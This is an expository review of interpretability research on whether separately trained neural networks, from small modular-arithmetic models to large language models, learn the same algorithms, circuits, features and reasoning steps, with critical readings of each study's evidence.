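Nanda and colleagues found that their network added modulo 113 by turning numbers into angles on a few circles, one for each frequency. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) asked whether other networks do the same and whether the method extends beyond addition. They trained networks on seven mathematical groups. A group is a set of things with a rule for combining any two of them, such as the numbers 0 to 112 with addition modulo 113. Another example, S₅, consists of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, combined by doing one rearrangement after the other.

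The network has to complete the group's multiplication table. In *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026), it trains on 40% of the S₅ table. The remaining 8,640 entries are for new pairs of rearrangements it saw separately in training, so it can fill them in only by learning the rule.

Chughtai and colleagues describe a method that works for any finite group. It replaces each element g with a matrix ρ(g), chosen so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the elements. Mathematicians call such a set of matrices a representation. The network then takes three steps:

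1. It looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. It multiplies them to get ρ(ab).
3. It gives each possible answer c the score tr(ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹)), where c⁻¹ undoes c and "tr" adds up the numbers on the matrix's diagonal.

If c is the right answer, c⁻¹ undoes ab, so the product is the identity matrix, which has the highest possible score. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the score is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), twice the score Nanda and colleagues found.

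All the networks seemed to use this method, but they didn't all use the same representations. S₅ has six nontrivial basic representations. In 50 training runs that differed only in their random seed, networks most often learned two, typically the same pair, but some learned different ones or more than two. They did not reliably learn the simplest ones. Chughtai and colleagues call this weak universality, meaning that networks share underlying principles but implement them somewhat arbitrarily. The results count against strong universality, in which the same features and circuits would appear every time. Chughtai and colleagues suggest that something like the periodic table Olah and colleagues hoped for may still be possible. It would list the features a network could have, and researchers would need to check which ones a particular network had learned.

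### The Clock and the Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found what looked like a second way to add. They trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and others with fixed attention that always weighted both numbers equally. Their main example of each kind placed the numbers on circles. The one with ordinary attention seemed to add the angles, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock algorithm. The other averaged the two points, which they call the Pizza algorithm because it works inside the circle.

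To see how averaging can give a sum, let w = 2πk/p, as before. The midpoint between the points for a and b is

cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The part in brackets is a direction that depends only on the sum, so all pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre. The factor in front says how far along the line the midpoint lies. It can be negative, which puts the midpoint on the other side of the centre, so the network uses absolute values to treat both ends of the line alike. The score for answer c is approximately

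|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)),

which is the Clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on the difference between a and b.

That factor is the method's weakness. On a 12-hour clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. A network can overcome this problem by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues restricted their main Pizza network to one circle, its accuracy fell from 100% to 32.8%.

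The factor also distinguishes the two methods, because it should make the score for the right answer depend on a − b in a Pizza network but not in a Clock network. Zhong and colleagues measured this on a scale from 0 (a − b matters) to 1 (it does not). The result was 0.17 for the equal-attention network and 0.85 for the ordinary one. When they isolated single circles in the equal-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

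They then trained networks that mixed the two kinds of attention. As the share of ordinary attention rose, the networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock. Wider networks switched at a higher share. All the networks in this comparison gave perfect answers, so nobody could have detected the change from the answers alone.

These two methods may cover only a minority of networks. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers and 6 to 12% of those with two to four layers passed a strict test for circular arrangements. Some of the others placed the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues left those for later study.

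### Two accounts of rearranging objects

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) challenged the matrix account for permutation groups such as S₅. They concluded that networks break the problem down using subgroups, which are smaller groups inside the full one.

For example, the rearrangements that leave object 5 in place form a subgroup of S₅. This subgroup divides the 120 rearrangements into five sets of 24, called cosets, according to where they send object 5. If b moves object 5 to place 2, and a moves whatever is in place 2 to place 4, then doing b and then a moves object 5 to place 4. A network that combines enough facts of this kind can work out the whole rearrangement.

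The coset and matrix accounts are closely related. A 5 × 5 grid of zeros and ones can represent a rearrangement of five objects, with a 1 in row 4, column 5 if the rearrangement moves object 5 to place 4. Each entry shows whether the rearrangement belongs to a certain coset, and multiplying two grids as matrices combines their rearrangements. In experiments by Chughtai and colleagues, one of the two representations that networks learned most often was this grid with a redundant dimension removed. Researchers could therefore find both cosets and matrices in the same weights and still disagree about how the network uses them.

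*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) similarly concludes that both accounts correctly describe individual neurons but do not explain precisely how the neurons work together. The paper's own explanation also failed for some of the 100 networks it examined, so there may be no single account that fits every network at this level of detail.

### A common plan for modular addition

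*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that the rival methods for modular addition are versions of one algorithm. The proposed algorithm is based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, under which the remainders from several divisions can identify a number. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder limits it to 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second to 10, 23, 36 and so on, so the number must be 10, the only one in both lists.

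This works because 91 is 7 × 13. A prime such as 59 has no such factors, so the networks use a looser method. Each frequency arranges the numbers in a different order around a circle, and each neuron responds to sums in one stretch of that circle. McCracken and colleagues call this stretch an approximate coset.

For example, 3 + 6 modulo 7 is 2. With frequency 1, the order around the circle is 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, and the stretch around 2 contains 1, 2 and 3. With frequency 2, the order is 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3, and the stretch around 2 contains 5, 2 and 6, so only 2 is in both stretches.

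They also calculated how many frequencies a network needs. Suppose it adds modulo n and uses m randomly chosen frequencies, so that the right answer scores m. With probability at least ρ, the right answer leads every other by more than δm if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For n = 113, four frequencies are enough for a 50% chance of a lead of a tenth of the top score, and six are enough for a 90% chance. The main network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five. If n were ten times larger, the network would need only about two more. The number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of n in experiments with many values of n, both in the two kinds of transformer and in networks without attention.

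On this view, the Clock and the Pizza are different ways to carry out the same plan, much as two programs can run the same search but store their data differently. Exact cosets are a special case of approximate ones, so the plan is also consistent with what Stander and colleagues found. However, McCracken and colleagues only conjecture that there is a common algorithm for all groups.

The plan fits many networks partly because it leaves open which frequencies a network uses and how the network combines the two numbers. It does correctly predict that the number of frequencies grows logarithmically with n in all but one type of network. Networks of that type, which have a single hidden layer and no learned vectors for the input numbers, use about n/2 frequencies.

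In a follow-up, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, question whether the Clock exists in practice. They trained hundreds of networks and also examined two that Zhong and colleagues had published, one of each kind. They model the input to a first-layer neuron as

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ),

where φ and ψ are fixed for each neuron. If the two are equal in every neuron, the inputs to all the neurons with one frequency together form a disc, just as the Pizza's averaging would produce. In the supposed Clock network, a disc accounted for more than 99% of the variation, and it looked nearly identical to the Pizza network's.

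This is good evidence that the two kinds of network start the same way, but it is less conclusive about the Clock. The Clock has to multiply a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b. The formula above only adds them, so it rules out the Clock by assumption, and the conclusion depends on how well the formula fits real neurons. Zhong and colleagues also compared the networks' final scores, which did differ.

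| What one compares | Is it the same across networks that add remainders? |
|---|---|
| The answers | Yes, once training succeeds |
| The plan of using several circles and choosing the answer that fits them all | Yes according to McCracken and colleagues, but Zhong and colleagues found many networks without clear circles |
| The way the network combines two numbers | Disputed |
| The frequencies | No, they vary with the random seed |

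Even the frequencies may differ less after longer training. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, trained three transformers to add modulo 53. When they first succeeded, after about 800 passes through the data, they used different frequencies. After 20,000 passes, with the usual penalty on large weights, they used nearly all of the 26 possible frequencies. Schiffman explains that spreading the computation across all the frequencies minimizes the total size of the weights.

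### Looking for what stays the same

Schiffman's main proposal is to stop comparing neurons and circuits, and look for a small part of the activations that does the work in every network. He calls this part an algorithmic core. To find it, he takes four steps:

1. **Combine activity and sensitivity.** Run the network on many inputs and record one layer's activations as the rows of a matrix H, after subtracting their average. Then calculate how much each relevant output would change if each activation changed slightly, and put these sensitivities in a matrix J. The product HJᵀ picks out directions in which the activations vary and to which the output responds.
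2. **Keep the leading directions.** A standard technique, singular value decomposition, ranks the directions in HJᵀ by importance. The first few, translated back into activations, form the core.
3. **Test the core.** Let P be the operation that keeps only the part of an activation vector h inside the core. If the network still works with Ph in place of h, the core is sufficient. If the network drops to chance with h − Ph, the core is necessary.
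4. **Fit a rule.** Write z for an activation's coordinates inside the core, and find the matrix A that best predicts each state from the one before, so that zₜ₊₁ ≈ Azₜ.

The simplest test used a random process with four states arranged in a ring. At each step, the process stays where it is with probability 0.75 and otherwise moves to the next state. Schiffman trained three small transformers, with different random seeds, to predict the next state. Each had 64 activations per position and a core of three dimensions. With the core alone, all three kept their accuracy of 74.8%, close to the maximum of 75%. Without it, their accuracy fell to between 24 and 26%, about the 25% expected by chance.

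The three networks' cores pointed in almost unrelated directions, at angles of 76 to 89 degrees to one another, but their fitted rules had nearly the same eigenvalues as the process itself. The process has a complex pair of eigenvalues, 0.75 ± 0.25i, which all three networks matched to two decimal places, and an eigenvalue of 0.50, for which the networks had 0.51, 0.49 and 0.48.

An eigenvalue λ of A is the factor by which A scales a vector v without changing its direction, so Av = λv. A complex pair of eigenvalues describes a rotation combined with a change in size. Here, each step turns the state by about 18 degrees and shrinks it to 79% of its length.

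Eigenvalues don't depend on the coordinates. Suppose a second network stores the same state as Sz, where S is any invertible matrix. Its rule is then SAS⁻¹, and applying this to the vector Sv gives

SAS⁻¹(Sv) = SAv = λ(Sv).

The vector changes from v to Sv, but λ stays the same. Comparing eigenvalues therefore avoids the problem Elhage and colleagues raised, that two identical computations can look different after a rotation.

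Still, matching eigenvalues are weaker evidence of a shared algorithm than they seem. The best prediction here depends only on the current state. Any three-dimensional code that distinguishes the four states and records nothing else would have the same eigenvalues, because the process determines which state tends to come next. The result shows that the networks kept the same information, but not that they processed it in the same way.

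### Two grammatical steps in six language models

Schiffman then looked for cores in GPT-2 Small, Medium and Large, Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 9B and Qwen2.5 32B. The first task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject. After "The key to the cabinets", for example, a model should give "is" a higher probability than "are", even though the nearest noun is plural.

In all six models, a single direction in a late layer controlled this choice. Schiffman scored the models by how often they preferred plural verbs more strongly after a plural subject than after a singular one:

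| Change to the activations | Score across the six models |
|---|---|
| None | 0.81–0.93 |
| Keep only the core | 0.92–1.00 |
| Remove the core | 0.10–0.24 |
| Reverse the core | 0.02–0.09 |

Removing the core pushed the models' scores well below the chance level of 0.5, probably because the other noun in these prompts always had the opposite number and the models began to match the verb to that noun instead. Reversing the core while a model wrote freely led to sentences such as "all men is created equal".

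The models' positions along this direction also correlated across families, with correlations from 0.62 to 0.94 that stayed positive after Schiffman corrected for whether the nouns were singular or plural. This is strong evidence that the models share a variable for grammatical number. But a variable is only part of an algorithm, and the direction doesn't show how a model works out which noun is the subject.

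The second task comes closer to testing a shared step. A model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Schiffman found that this behaviour depended on two cores, one at the repeated name ("John") and one at the last word. Together they take up 1.6 to 4.8% of the dimensions available at each position. He fitted a matrix that predicts the second core's state from the first's, then tested it by swapping in the first core's state from a matching prompt in which Mary is the repeated name. The matrix, fitted without any such swaps, predicted 61 to 87% of the resulting change in the second core.

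He then moved each model's matrix into the other five. Since the models use different coordinates, he first fitted linear maps between their cores on half of 652 shared pairs of prompts, and then tested the result on the other half:

| Receiving model | Change explained by its own matrix | Change explained by the other models' matrices, on average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 87% | 89% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 61% | 50% |
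| GPT-2 Large | 74% | 50% |
| Llama-3.1 | 81% | 63% |
| Gemma-2 | 83% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5 | 79% | 51% |
| Average | 77% | 60% |

When Schiffman shuffled the prompts used to fit the maps, the matrices taken from the other model explained about 0%. So a rule learned from one model can predict much of what an intervention does inside another, even one from a different company with far more parameters. This similarity goes well beyond both models answering "Mary".

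The average is somewhat higher than the typical result. Without GPT-2 Small, it is about 55% for borrowed matrices and 76% for a model's own. Six of the 30 transfers were between versions of GPT-2. The linear maps could also account for some of the transfer results. If every model records the same names at both positions, a map fitted at each position may recover much of the relation between the positions, even if the models' layers move the information between them in different ways.

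Both tasks are short, and each depends on choosing a single word. A model solving a hard mathematics problem has to repeatedly decide which step to take next. Schiffman leaves open-ended reasoning for future work.

### Agreeing on the answer for different reasons

Chlenski and colleagues found less agreement when they tested which parts of a text models rely on. They gave their eleven models 3,270 yes-or-no questions, each with a passage, and measured how strongly each model favoured one answer. Then they deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and measured how much that preference changed. If two models reach their answers in the same way, deleting a given sentence should affect both similarly.

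They compared the models in pairs, using the share of variation in one model that the other accounts for (r²). The attention figures cover only models with open weights, except that the last row uses the open models' attention to predict deletion effects in all eleven:

| What they compared | Median r² |
|---|---|
| Preference for yes or no | 0.718 |
| Effect of deleting a sentence | 0.451 |
| Effect of deleting a word | 0.168 |
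| Average attention to each part of the prompt | 0.904 |
| One model's attention and another's deletion effects | 0.002 |

The models agreed more on the answers than on which sentences mattered. Their agreement on the sentences was 0.451, well above the 0.175 that shuffling the effects produced but far below the estimated 0.913 or more for perfect agreement with some measurement noise.

Two models can have almost the same attention patterns, but those patterns show almost nothing about which sentences affect the answer, so similar attention is poor evidence that two models reason alike. Deleting a sentence also changed different models' activations by similar amounts (0.843), but the changes were much less similar in how far they pointed towards yes or no (0.201).

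The gap between 0.718 and 0.451 needs care. If two models both know most of the answers, both will favour yes on one group of questions and no on the other. That alone produces a high r², even if their confidence on individual questions is unrelated. Chlenski and colleagues checked this by separating the questions:

| Questions included | Agreement on preference | Agreement on deletion effects |
|---|---|---|
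| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| The answer is yes | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| The answer is no | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| The answer is yes, and both models are right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| The answer is no, and both models are right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

Most of the gap disappears when the questions have the same answer, and it reverses when both models are right. The last two rows don't prove that models agree more on reasons than on answers, because selecting only correct responses removes much of the variation in preferences. Agreement on which sentences matter is more stable, staying moderate at about 0.43 to 0.56 however one divides the questions.

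Agreement was higher when one sentence clearly settled the question. For the third of prompts where a sentence gave the strongest support, Qwen2.5-14B identified the passage sentence with the most influence on GPT-4o 82% of the time, compared with 29% by chance. For the other prompts, the figure was 47%. A model that learned a fact in training may not need the sentence that states it, so two models can respond differently to a deletion even if they process passages in the same way. Schiffman may have found more in common because a single noun or name settles the answer in his tasks.

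### Shared neurons and features

A stricter kind of universality would require separately trained models to have matching neurons. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) compared five separately trained copies of GPT-2 Small in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*. They recorded each neuron's activity over five million tokens and looked for a neuron in another copy that was active on the same tokens. They counted a neuron as universal if its correlation with its best match was at least 0.5 higher than its best correlation in a randomly mixed version of the other copy.

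About 5.7% of neurons counted as universal at the latest stage of training studied. The share was 11.3% with a threshold of 0.4 and 2.4% with a threshold of 0.6. More than 80% of universal neurons stayed universal at later stages.

Nandan and colleagues report that switching off the universal neurons changed the model's predictions substantially, while switching off all the others had little effect. If this is right, GPT-2 Small can lose about 94% of these neurons with little effect on its predictions, which is surprising enough to need replication. The low share of matching neurons doesn't rule out a shared algorithm. In Schiffman's small networks, the same information lay in nearly unrelated directions, and a neuron-by-neuron search could easily miss that.

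Features often stand for one recognisable concept, which may make them a better unit of comparison. However, each sparse autoencoder learns its own dictionary of features, and Chlenski and colleagues cite earlier findings that dictionaries trained with different random seeds are not very consistent. A difference between two models' dictionaries may therefore come from the autoencoders and not the models. But Nandan and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found significant alignment between the features of different models. Both findings can be true if the dictionaries divide up a similar space in different ways.

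*What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) avoids dictionaries by starting from a fixed list of 58 Python constructs and 57 Rust constructs, such as loops and imports. For each construct, Wilam found the neurons active in every prompt containing it, then removed those also active when the keyword appeared only in places like comments. The share of neurons that remained shows how much of the activity is specific to the construct rather than the keyword.

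He compared two models that write code, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. The rankings of which constructs had the most specific neurons were similar in the two models, with correlations of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. But the share of these neurons was highest around layers 17 to 19 in Qwen and in layers 6 and 7 in DeepSeek, so someone who finds the right layer for an intervention in one model has to search again in the other. The similar rankings show that the models devote specific neurons to many of the same constructs, but not that those neurons do the same thing.

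## Do large models share a set of reusable reasoning steps?

Large models write many of the same kinds of reasoning steps, such as checking a result or working backwards from a goal. Researchers can also trigger some of these steps by changing a model's activations. There is much less evidence that two models do the same thing internally when they write the same kind of step.

### Steps people can recognise in the text

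*Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Kargupta, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 elements of reasoning drawn from research on human thought. They include operations such as backtracking, ways of organising information such as by cause or by place, and forms of self-monitoring such as judging one's own progress. GPT-4.1 marked where each element appeared in about 192,000 traces (written records of reasoning) from 18 sources. The sources were 16 text models that answered the same 10,612 questions, one audio model, and a curated set of examples of reasoning about images.

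Two reasoning elements, putting steps in order and reasoning forward from known facts, were common in nearly every model. Otherwise the models differed widely. On average, an element appeared in 59.7% of the traces from s1.1-32B but in 12.2% of those from DeepHermes-3-Llama-3-8B. Models that wrote longer traces tended to show more elements.

The models are also not independent, because at least six of them were trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, which is itself in the sample. These six come from two families and range from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, but their averages all lie between 31.5% and 36.0%. Training on the same text may be enough to make models write similar steps.

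Kargupta and colleagues conclude that models tend to neglect the elements that go with success. They measure the link between an element and success by

log[P(element and success) / (P(element) × P(success))],

counting negative values as zero. Logical coherence appeared in 91% of traces and scored only 0.091 on average, while organising information by place appeared in 9.8% and scored 0.252. But this measure favours rare elements. P(element and success) is never larger than P(success), so the score cannot exceed log[1 / P(element)]. For an element in 91% of traces, that limit is about 0.09 with natural logarithms or 0.14 with base 2, so logical coherence scored fairly close to the maximum. For an element in 9.8% of traces, the limit is above 2. The case is stronger for judging one's own progress, which appeared in 53.5% of traces and scored 0.031, far below its limit of at least 0.6.

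For comparison, 18 people solved some of the problems while thinking aloud, which gave 54 traces. The participants used more abstraction than the models did. One problem asks whether dominoes can cover a chessboard that is missing two diagonally opposite corners. A participant noticed that both corners have the same colour, while every domino covers one black and one white square, and finished in 166 tokens. DeepSeek-R1 used 7,632 tokens and went back and forth over the colours of the corners. The human sample is small, and Kargupta and colleagues present it as a reference point, not a benchmark.

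Some reasoning steps may also affect how much a model can learn. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) examines four habits: verification, backtracking, setting subgoals, and backward chaining (working back from the goal). A model's initial tendency to use them was crucial to whether it improved through reinforcement learning. Some models lacked the habits at first, but after a small amount of training on them, those models also improved significantly. Models therefore don't all start with the same steps, but they can acquire them.

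Kargupta and colleagues found that backtracking on algorithmic problems accompanied failure slightly more often than success. This doesn't contradict the training result, since a model probably backtracks most on the problems it finds hardest.

### Recurring steps as named subroutines

If a step really is reusable, one should be able to write it down once and call on it in new problems. Lei, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Reusable Agent Subroutines from Experience*, built a system that does this automatically:

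1. An agent attempts a set of training problems, and the system keeps the attempts that reached the right answer.
2. A language model gives each step a short name, such as "verify alibi consistency", and merges similar names.
3. For each of the most common steps, the model reads up to five examples and writes general instructions. A library holds at most five of these subroutines.
4. On a new problem, the agent picks a subroutine and tells it what to focus on. A separate call to the model carries out the instructions.

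They tested this on five tasks, including solving murder mysteries, working out where a character believes an object is, and judging whether basketball teams' proposed deals follow the league's rules. Compared with an agent that had only general tools, average accuracy rose from 38.8% to 67.4% for DeepSeek-V3 and from 68.2% to 77.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the agent could only look up and read the same instructions, the averages were 51.8% for DeepSeek-V3 and 66.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The benefit of a written strategy therefore depended heavily on how the model carried it out.

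DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each produced a library of subroutines from its own successful attempts. Lei and colleagues compared the two libraries by reading them and found related subroutines that divide the work differently. For the murder mysteries, both libraries cover means, motive and opportunity, but DeepSeek's combines several kinds of evidence in one subroutine while Gemini's separates them. For scheduling meetings, DeepSeek's library has five subroutines and Gemini's has one. Some of this overlap would arise however the models worked, because nobody can solve a murder mystery without considering the suspects' motives.

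They also gave Gemini 2.5 Flash's libraries, unchanged, to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Accuracy rose on all five tasks. To see how much of that gain might come from the written steps, one can compare it with another of their tests, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash used tools with no names or instructions that still made separate calls to the model:

| Task | Gain for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite from the borrowed library (points) | Advantage of the library over blank tools for Gemini 2.5 Flash (points) |
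|---|---|---|
| Murder mysteries | 14.7 | 3.0 |
| Where a character believes an object is | 12.3 | 21.7 |
| Assigning people to tasks | 10.7 | 4.0 |
| Basketball rules | 32.8 | 3.0 |
| Scheduling meetings | 12.3 | 39.0 |

The borrowed library helped most with the basketball rules. The original model had done almost as well on those rules with blank tools as with the library, so much of the gain may come from splitting the work into separate calls. The object and meeting tasks are better evidence that the content of the steps transfers. However, both models are from Google's Gemini series, and Lei and colleagues compared the borrowed libraries only with an ordinary agent, not with libraries that Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite made itself.

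### Finding a step in the activations

The subroutines are text, and a model could follow them without ever having used such steps before. Lippl and colleagues looked for steps that a model already uses, by starting from its activations. Their method, AlgoTrace, has five stages:

1. **Cluster.** Run Phi-4 on written solutions to a problem, record the residual stream at layer 17 of 40 for every token, and sort these vectors into 50 clusters of similar ones.
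2. **Label.** Look at the tokens in each cluster and the text around them. The researchers did this by hand, and GPT-4o did it separately from 50 examples per cluster.
3. **Extract.** Average the outputs of 35 attention heads over all the tokens in a cluster. The result is a vector v. The researchers chose these heads because they matter in simple tasks such as naming a word's opposite.
4. **Inject.** Replace the residual stream h with h + αv while the model writes, where α sets the strength.
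5. **Measure.** Count a behaviour that the step should produce.

The main problem was to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. The behaviour for the nearest-neighbour step was measured by the share of routes that always go to the closest unvisited city. This share rose by as much as 56.1% over its normal level.

That figure is the largest effect over six layers and all the positive strengths they tried, and they picked the best setting separately for each result. They also report what happened with a single setting for every vector:

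| Vector | Behaviour measured | Best setting | Layer 17, strength 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | Share of nearest-neighbour routes | +56.1% | +0.7% |
| Generate a path | Number of different routes | +143.9% | +58.4% |
| Compute a distance | Tokens before the first distance sum | −86.5% | −85.9% |
| Give the final answer | Tokens before the final answer | −81.5% | −60.5% |
| Compare or verify (first cluster) | Number of comparison words | +1103.7% | +30.5% |
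| Compare or verify (second cluster) | Number of verification words | +706.5% | −26.1% |

Three of the effects largely persist. The nearest-neighbour effect almost disappears, which the researchers attribute to that step happening in slightly earlier layers. With the fixed setting, none of the six vectors increases the number of verification words.

Choosing the best of many settings can also make an unrelated vector look effective. At its best setting, the first "compare or verify" vector raised the share of nearest-neighbour routes by 37.9%, although the two should be unrelated. Strong injections can also disrupt the model's other work. At the setting where this vector produced the most comparison words, the number of different routes the model proposed fell by 95.5%. The nearest-neighbour vector was more selective, reducing that number by only 4.2% at its best setting.

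A vector might also work by making certain words more likely, without triggering any procedure. To test this, Lippl and colleagues built a substitute for each vector from the 100 tokens it favoured most. The substitute for the nearest-neighbour vector had less than half the effect of the original (21.1% against 56.1%), so favoured words do not seem to explain the whole effect. The substitute for the first "compare or verify" vector produced even more comparison words than the original, so that vector's effect could come from vocabulary alone.

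### Combining steps and using them in other tasks

If reasoning steps are reusable, a model should also be able to combine them. Lippl and colleagues tested this with two simple skills, naming the last point on a path and choosing the option with the higher reward. In the combined task, a model might be given the paths B-O-Q-D-A and C-W-V, with rewards of 65 for A, 15 for V and 75 for Y. The answer is A, because the paths end at A and V, and A has the higher reward. Y doesn't count because it isn't on either path.

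Llama-3-8B could combine two skills after seeing worked examples but not without them. When the researchers extracted a vector for each skill and injected the sum, the model did nearly as well without examples as it normally did with them, as one would expect if the later layers can read the two directions separately. They repeated the test with Phi-4, Phi-4-Reasoning and three sizes of Qwen, and injecting the sum worked in some models but not in others. They suggest that models may combine steps in different ways. If so, describing a shared strategy would require each model's rules for combining steps as well as a list of the shared steps.

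Some evidence suggests that a reasoning step can carry over from one task to another. Researchers used short exercises to extract one vector for naming the first point of a path and another for naming the last, then injected them into Phi-4 while it planned a route. The "first" vector made Phi-4 mention the route's first city more often, and the "last" vector made it mention the last city more often. Neither vector increased mentions of the other city.

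Transfer from competition mathematics was less specific. Vectors from the model's work on AIME problems raised the share of nearest-neighbour routes and the number of different routes, but the vectors for solving equations, verifying, planning the final answer and reasoning about space all had similar, modest effects. Solving an equation has little to do with visiting the nearest city, so these vectors may have pushed Phi-4 towards a generally more thorough style.

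Lippl and colleagues found that Phi-4-Reasoning usually began with a nearest-neighbour route and then improved it, while Phi-4 more often tried every route or guessed. However, they got the activations by running both models' texts through Phi-4, so the comparison shows how the texts differ when one network processes them, but not whether Phi-4-Reasoning's own activations form the same clusters.

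*Algorithmic Primitives and Compositional Geometry of Reasoning in Language Models*, the conference abstract for this work, states that primitives transfer between models. The experiments in the full paper support this claim less strongly than the abstract suggests, because the researchers extracted the skill vectors separately for each model. A direct test would fit a map between two models' activations on the same texts, use it to convert a vector from the first model, and check whether the converted vector triggers the same step in the second. Schiffman's transfer of fitted rules between language models resembles this test, but the task was choosing a name rather than solving a multi-step problem.

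### Does training add new steps?

It is unclear whether training a base model (one trained only to predict text) to reason adds new reasoning steps or teaches it when to use steps it already has. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) tested this by trying to make a base model reason like the reasoning model trained from it, using only a few vectors.

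They first used a small sparse autoencoder to sort the reasoning model's sentences into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result. For each category, they trained a vector that pushes the base model towards the words the reasoning model would write. Then they let the base model solve problems. Whenever the two models disagreed about the next token, the reasoning model's activations determined the category, and the program added that category's vector to the base model. The outcome measure was the share of the accuracy gap that this hybrid closed:

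(hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base).

Three of the reasoning models come from the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, which makes them easy to compare:

| Reasoning model | Further training | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MATH500 (harder problems) | Other competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Rewards for correct answers | 93.6% | 59.8% | 49.2% |
| QwQ-32B | Example solutions, then rewards | 29.1% | 14.3% | 16.3% |
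| R1-Distill-32B | Solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 | 31.8% | 14.8% | 12.5% |

On school mathematics, the hybrid based on Open-Reasoner-Zero was right 95.5% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the base model and 97.2% for the reasoning model. The program changed only about 12% of the tokens. Across all four models trained purely with rewards, the hybrids closed about 76% of the gap. Across the four models trained purely on another model's solutions, they closed about 8.5%. (The paper gives 11%, which matches its results only if one includes QwQ.)

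Venhoff and colleagues conclude that training with rewards mainly teaches a model when to use steps it already has, while training on another model's solutions teaches it new ones. Their control tests support the claim about rewards. For two of the reward-trained models, the full method closed about 77% of the gap, while choosing categories at random closed only 20 to 28% and using random directions made the base model worse.

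The experiment still doesn't fully support the title. The reasoning model runs alongside the base model throughout and determines when to intervene and which step to take, so the base model never carries out a strategy alone. All four reward-trained models also come from Qwen2.5, and *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* found that some models initially lack useful habits. The researchers acknowledge that the low figures for the other models could be partly due to a weakness in how they trained the vectors.

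Although the categories for models trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions were about as clear and consistent as those for the reward-trained models, their vectors did little to make the base model solve problems like its reasoning version. So a model's sentences can fit a recognisable category even when the same method finds no equivalent step in a closely related model.

### One rule, two ways to apply it

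Researchers can compare models in more detail on abstract patterns, because they can trace every stage of a short problem. They show a model sequences such as "cat dog cat" and "sun cup sun", then have it complete "pen map". The rule is ABA, so the answer is "pen". If the rule were ABB, the answer would be "map". The words are arbitrary, so information about which words usually occur together doesn't help.

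Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found three groups of attention heads that solve this in Llama 3 70B, which was right 95% of the time:

1. In early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" compare the words in each example and record whether the third word plays the role of A or B.
2. In middle layers, "symbolic induction heads" use the examples to predict which role comes next.
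3. In late layers, "retrieval heads" find the word that has this role in the unfinished sequence.

One test of the first stage used pairs of prompts in which the third word was the same but played a different role, as in "cat dog cat" and "dog cat cat". Copying the activations at that word from one prompt into the other shifted the model towards the answer for the other rule, so the activations must contain the role as well as the word. Removing the most important heads in any of the three groups quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to almost zero. However, the outputs of the first two groups also retain some information about the particular words, so the roles are not perfectly abstract.

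This resembles the steps Lippl and colleagues looked for. Yang and colleagues found that most heads in the second group also produce "function vectors", which AlgoTrace adapts to extract a step.

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (November 2026), Li and Webb trained small transformers from scratch on a similar task with one worked example. These networks also developed symbol abstraction heads, but not the other two groups of heads. They stored the two words of the unfinished sequence in separate parts of the residual stream. For one of the rules, they rotated these parts so that the other word ended up where the network reads its answer. The networks share Llama's way of recognising the rule but apply the rule differently.

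Li and Webb also developed a test that works on other kinds of network. Let e_A be the average activation at the third word when it has role A, and e_B the average when it has role B. They replace the activation z with

z − e_A + e_B

and count how often the network switches to the other rule's answer. The small transformers switched in 100% of cases when trained with 10,000 different words. So did a network with no attention at all, which therefore cannot contain any of the three groups of heads. The test shows that a network represents the rule in a form that researchers can swap, but not how the network works the rule out or applies it.

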